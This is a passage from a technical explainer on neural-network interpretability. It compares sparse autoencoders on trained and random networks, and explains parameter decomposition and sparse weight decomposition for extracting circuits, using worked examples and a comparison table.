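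A language model wrote a description of each entry from examples, then judged whether the words marked in a set of texts matched the entry's activity. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a further control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

A random network can still pass on structure from its input. If every "cat" enters the network as the same vector, later layers can produce a recognisable pattern for "cat" without any training. A dictionary entry for that pattern is easy to describe, but it describes a property of the text. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks might increase the sparse structure of their inputs, but they don't determine which explanation is right.

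They found one difference between trained and random models that the usual scores don't show. They measured the entropy of each entry's activity over different tokens, which is zero if the entry responds to only one token. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, which fits a gradual shift from individual words to more abstract features. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way.

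In other comparisons, autoencoders gave better results on trained networks than on random ones. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by its interpretability scores, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are, so a random network has less sparse structure to pass on from its input.

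A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned, although individual entries may still reflect something it did learn. The researchers scored only 100 entries per dictionary, so they could have missed a small group of complex features. Training the dictionary may also matter less than expected. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

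### From activity to weights

A dictionary fitted to a layer's activity describes that activity at one moment, but not how the weights produce it. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights themselves into components. Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. developed such methods in 2025. In VPD, a 2026 version, each component reads from one direction and writes to another, and a selector determines which components each input needs. The components are trained to sum to the original weights and to reproduce the model's outputs while using few of them for any one input.

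Suppose a component reads from the dense pattern for "kitten", (½, ½, ½, ½), and writes to two later units in the proportions (0.6, 0.8). It has eight non-zero weights, four of 0.3 and four of 0.4. Removing the component deletes the whole signal for a kitten but changes nothing for an adult cat, whose pattern, (½, −½, ½, −½), is at right angles to the one the component reads. The component has one clear role, but it involves every unit in the first layer, as a dictionary entry can.

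*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* also limits the number of units involved. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²,

where h is the layer's input, while allowing at most K non-zero weights in A and B together. Between the two matrices sits a row of new units. Each reads from the few inputs with a non-zero weight in its column of A and writes to the few outputs with a non-zero weight in its row of B.

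A dense matrix can have exact sparse factors. For example, a larger, 16-unit version of the rotation between the local and dense codes has 256 weights, all non-zero, but it is the product of two matrices with only 64 non-zero weights each. Each new unit connects to four inputs and four outputs, even though the full matrix connects every input to every output. Most trained matrices don't factor this exactly, so the method has to accept some error. It measures that error on real activity, which aims to preserve what the matrix does with the inputs it normally receives.

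Yan and colleagues tested the new units on tasks such as choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer. Like Arora and colleagues, they then set the remaining units to their average activity to test whether the top units were sufficient, and set the top units to their average activity to test whether they were necessary. Most experiments replaced a single MLP matrix, in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. They compared circuits only when the replacements' losses before pruning were within 0.001 of each other.

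At equal loss, the sparse factors reached the same scores with fewer connections and fewer units than transcoders or a modified version of VPD, and fitting them took less than 1% as much data. The advantage in connections is partly built in, because a transcoder feature in GPT-2 Small can read from 768 channels and write to 768, so ten features can have 15,360 connections. However, exact factorisations with dense factors didn't give the same benefit, which suggests that the sparse connections matter, not just the new units. The comparison is less informative about parameter decomposition, because the original version of VPD didn't reproduce the model accurately enough to be compared and Yan and colleagues had to change its training objective.

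When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors from each replacement could add up, so they trained the non-zero weights further to reduce the loss. The circuits therefore describe an adjusted copy of the model rather than the original. Training sparse models from scratch, or bridging from them to dense ones, has a similar problem, but it is milder here because the copy starts from the original weights.

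### Which sense of "localised" applies

The three senses from the first section apply differently to these methods, in which an entry, a component or a new unit is localised instead of one of the network's own units.

| Method | Readable | Dependent | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Often from one entry, with gaps due to absorption | Only where deleting or changing an entry alters the output | Uncertain, even for entries with clear descriptions |
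| Parameter decomposition | Not the aim | The selected components should reproduce the output | Needs a separate test |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Not the aim | Supported for groups of units on the tested tasks | Needs a separate test |

Sparse autoencoders mainly support claims about readability, because their training loss rewards reconstruction and does not depend on what later layers do with the activity. Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature that is easy to describe in words. The experiment on "short" established dependence only by intervening on the entry. Exclusivity is even harder to establish, because a combined entry such as "blue square" carries two features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports both hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in autoencoder entries.

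The two weight methods come closer to showing dependence because they test whether a few parts can reproduce the model's behaviour. The evidence for sparse weight decomposition concerns a group of units on one task, usually within a single matrix, so it doesn't establish that any one unit is necessary or that the group serves no other task. Sparse weight decomposition is also the only one of the three methods that directly limits how many of the network's own units each part can involve, whereas a dictionary entry or a parameter component may involve all of them.
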